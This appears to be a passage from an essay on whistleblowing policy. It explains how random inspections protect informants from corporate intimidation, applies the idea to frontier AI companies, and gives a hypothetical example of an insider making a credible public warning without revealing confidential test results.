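Suppose a regulator inspects a company whenever an employee complains, and never otherwise. When an inspector arrives, the company then knows that somebody has complained. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows how a guilty company can exploit this. It threatens to punish the likely informants if an inspector ever arrives. The employees keep quiet, so no inspector arrives and the company never has to carry out the threat.

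Their remedy is to inspect some companies that nobody has complained about. An employee can then plausibly deny having caused an inspection, and a company that relies on threats has to carry them out even when no employee has complained. The table uses payoffs from one of their illustrations. An employee who knows of misconduct values an inspection at 4 if she reported it and at 1 if she kept quiet.

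| Inspections after a complaint | Inspections without one | Punishment needed to silence her | Average punishment the company must inflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 8% | 4.3 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 40% | 7 | 2.8 |

In the last row, an employee who reports has an 80% chance of an inspection worth 4 − 7 = −3 to her, or −2.4 on average. If she keeps quiet, she has a 40% chance of an inspection worth 1 − 7 = −6, which also averages −2.4. With any smaller punishment, she would be better off reporting. Punishing people also hurts the company, which may lose good staff or face a lawsuit, so at some point the company does better to let them speak or to behave well.

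Random inspections are expensive, but the regulator can afford more of them if it leaves some complaints uninvestigated. If it inspects after 40% of complaints and 20% of the time otherwise, an inspection is twice as likely after a complaint as without one, which gives employees the same cover as the last row. A government may find it hard to defend deliberately ignoring a complaint, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel accept that it might prefer to follow up every one.

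They advise an authority to get complaints flowing first and scale up enforcement afterwards. An authority can't tell how much misconduct there is from the number of complaints at a single level of enforcement, because few complaints could mean good behaviour or frightened staff. It can learn more by changing the level. Suppose a regulator inspects 10% of companies with complaints and 5% of the others, and employees complain at 30% of companies. It then raises the inspection rates to 40% and 20%, and complaints fall to 12%. Inspections are still twice as likely after a complaint, so employees have the same reasons to speak as before. The fall must therefore come from changed behaviour at 18% of companies or more.

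Chassang and Padró i Miquel give a suggestive example from Britain. Until 2004, the panel that investigated the accounts of public companies acted only on complaints, and it received about four a year. It then began checking companies that nobody had complained about, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. Auditors may have felt safer reporting their clients, but accounting standards were changing at the same time, so the new policy may not have caused the rise. The published version of the paper, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), keeps the main conclusion that authorities stop receiving information if they respond to it too closely.

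The result supports not treating silence as reassurance, but it only partly applies to AI, because there are too few frontier companies for the statistical method to work well. The small number of companies would also make random visits practical. Embedded evaluators might also give employees some cover, since the evaluators could have found a problem without a tip. Neither measure would protect someone like Coxon, who warned the public under his own name. Deniability can also protect malicious informants, which is another reason to begin with an inspection rather than a penalty.

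### What a warner can say without revealing secrets

An insider can make a warning much easier to weigh without publishing a document. Anna, for example, could say:

> I ran tests of the monitoring software from May to August, and I have seen written results that I can't publish. The head of the testing team has them, and an outside evaluator with access to the model could repeat the tests in a week. My manager refused me a promotion in April. I gave up $400,000 in shares when I left, and I own no shares in any competitor. I think there is a 70% chance that the company will report a serious failure of this software by 30 June 2027. If an evaluator with full access repeats the tests and finds nothing, I will say publicly that I was wrong.

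The statement contains no method of attack and no test result, but a regulator can learn from it whom to question and what to ask for. Anna should still show it to a lawyer first, because some agreements forbid employees even to mention that a test took place.

Anna's description of the kind of evidence lets listeners tell a test from a rumour. Naming someone who could confirm it is also risky for her if she is bluffing, because that person could contradict her. She might worry that mentioning the promotion will discredit her, but reporters would probably find out about it anyway.

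The prediction has to be about something outsiders can see. Anna's version depends on the company reporting the failure, so a failure it hid would count against her. She could reduce this problem by choosing something a customer or regulator would also notice.

Anna's promise to admit a mistake is useful because it specifies a test she could fail. If an evaluator found nothing and she then said the real danger lay somewhere else, listeners would have good reason to trust her less next time.

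An insider whose warning rests on judgement alone should say so. Saying "I have no documents, and I haven't seen the company break a rule" stops journalists from hunting for a hidden memo and then treating its absence as proof of a hoax, even if it sounds weak. If Coxon's thread had included what he told Axios about Anthropic and what he had or hadn't seen at OpenAI, his critics could have spent less time asking for evidence and more time on his reasons for expecting a catastrophe.
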